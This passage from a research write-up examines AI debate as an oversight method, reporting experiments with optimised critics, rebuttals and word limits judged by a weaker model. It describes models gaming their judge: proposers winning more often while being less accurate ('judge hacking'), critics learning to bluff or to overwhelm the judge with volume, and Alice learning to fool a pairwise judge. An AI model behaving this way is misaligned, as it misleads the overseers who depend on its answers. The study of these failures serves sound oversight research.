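The ordinary critique changes which solution the proposer picks. The most damaging critique lowers both scores without changing the choice, so it doesn't make the proposer more accurate.

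For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the speeches and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B judged them. The researchers also tried other debaters and judges, and saw the same general pattern. An optimised critic draws ten of the 50 critiques of a solution at random, with repeats allowed, and uses the one that hurts the solution most. The chance that it uses one of the ten most damaging critiques is

1 − (40/50)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

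compared with 20% for an ordinary critic. This is a large change in how effective the critiques are, at least according to the judge.

The 28 questions came from programming problems, ARC-AGI puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When there was no critic and the proposer picked solutions, it won more often on the programming problems but became less accurate, which is judge hacking. On the puzzles, it became about 20 points more accurate.

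Adding an ordinary critic generally improved accuracy, and it reduced judge hacking on both programming and Lean. Optimising the critic made no detectable difference on any of the three kinds of task. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles, but optimising it produced no further measurable gain.

Longer debates helped on every task except Lean, where the rebuttal made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Debate on Lean also helped less than giving the proposer more room to think, while the reverse was true on the other two tasks. One possible reason is that the judge couldn't run Lean, and a confident claim that a theorem exists in Lean's library is hard to assess without looking it up.

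With so few questions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from better critiques. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually when it led to an input that made the program fail. It did harm on a problem where even the best critiques included no such input.

The judge also sometimes favoured unsound critiques. One wrong program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a small network. In the simplest test, a walker starts in the middle of a line of three points and has to reach both ends. The first move reaches one end, and the other takes four more moves on average, for a total of 5, but the formula gives 6. A weak critique gave the average as 6, which matched the formula, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A strong critique gave the average as 4, as evidence that the formula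 was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to 0%. Arcadia Alignment presents the strong critique as a successful counterexample, but it reached the correct verdict on the program through a calculation that was also off by 1.

In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved the proposer's choices a lot, presumably because one unlucky critique affected the average less. Picking out the most damaging critiques added almost no further improvement, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

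### Would real training agree?

Best-of-N can select only from speeches that the model already produces, and a trick like impersonating the judge cannot spread from one question to the next. The debaters in the study also had no private reasoning, so a critic would sometimes announce several flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic. Finally, the proposer may not have become good enough at fooling ordinary critics for a better critic to help.

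Preliminary tests suggest that improving the critic could matter more in real training. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Over thousands of debates, Alice could learn what a frozen critic tends to miss.

*RLAC* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't reward a critic for being persuasive. A model writes a biography, for instance, and the critic names one fact that is probably wrong. An outside checker compares that fact with Wikipedia and rewards the critic only if the fact is wrong. Critics trained alongside the writer were more effective than fixed ones. Training may therefore be more valuable when a critic can win only by finding real errors, because a critic facing a gullible judge uses some of its training to learn to bluff.

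### Did the rule do it?

Arcadia Alignment found that adding a turn for a critique helped, but improving what the critic wrote in it did not. Adding the turn changes the arguments as well as the rules, so these results don't show that only the rules matter.

The study's design gives good reason to think that the benefit came through the arguments. If the presence of a critic only made the judge more suspicious and lowered every score by 0.2, the two solutions in the table above would score 0.50 and 0.60, and the proposer would still pick the wrong one. Critiques make the proposer more accurate only if they lower the scores of wrong solutions more than those of right ones.

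The critic's stance can't explain this difference, because it was told never to concede and it attacked every solution. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, a judge could learn a lot just from whether the critic agreed. Here, only the content of the critiques could help the judge tell right from wrong. Researchers could test this by replacing each critique with one written for a different solution, which should lower accuracy if the content matters.

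Another limitation is that the study compared ordinary critiques with ones the judge found more damaging, which weren't necessarily more accurate. A more damaging critique might contain a better counterexample or just a bolder mistake. The result therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit from more accurate critiques.

Kenton and colleagues tried two new rules that involved no opponent, and neither helped. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose the better one, and Alice learned to fool it even faster. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

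The word limit is the clearest case of a rule deciding the outcome of training. With similar models and the same kind of judge, Alice learned mathematics when there was a limit, but Bob took over the debate when there wasn't. We don't know how the limit works. It may only keep each critique too short to overwhelm the judge, or it may also stop Bob from learning to rely on volume. Researchers could test this by telling a Bob trained without a limit to write at most 100 words, then showing his new critiques to the same judge. If the judge became reliable again, length alone would have been the problem. If Bob still misled the judge, training without the limit would have changed his arguments in a way that adding it afterward couldn't fix.
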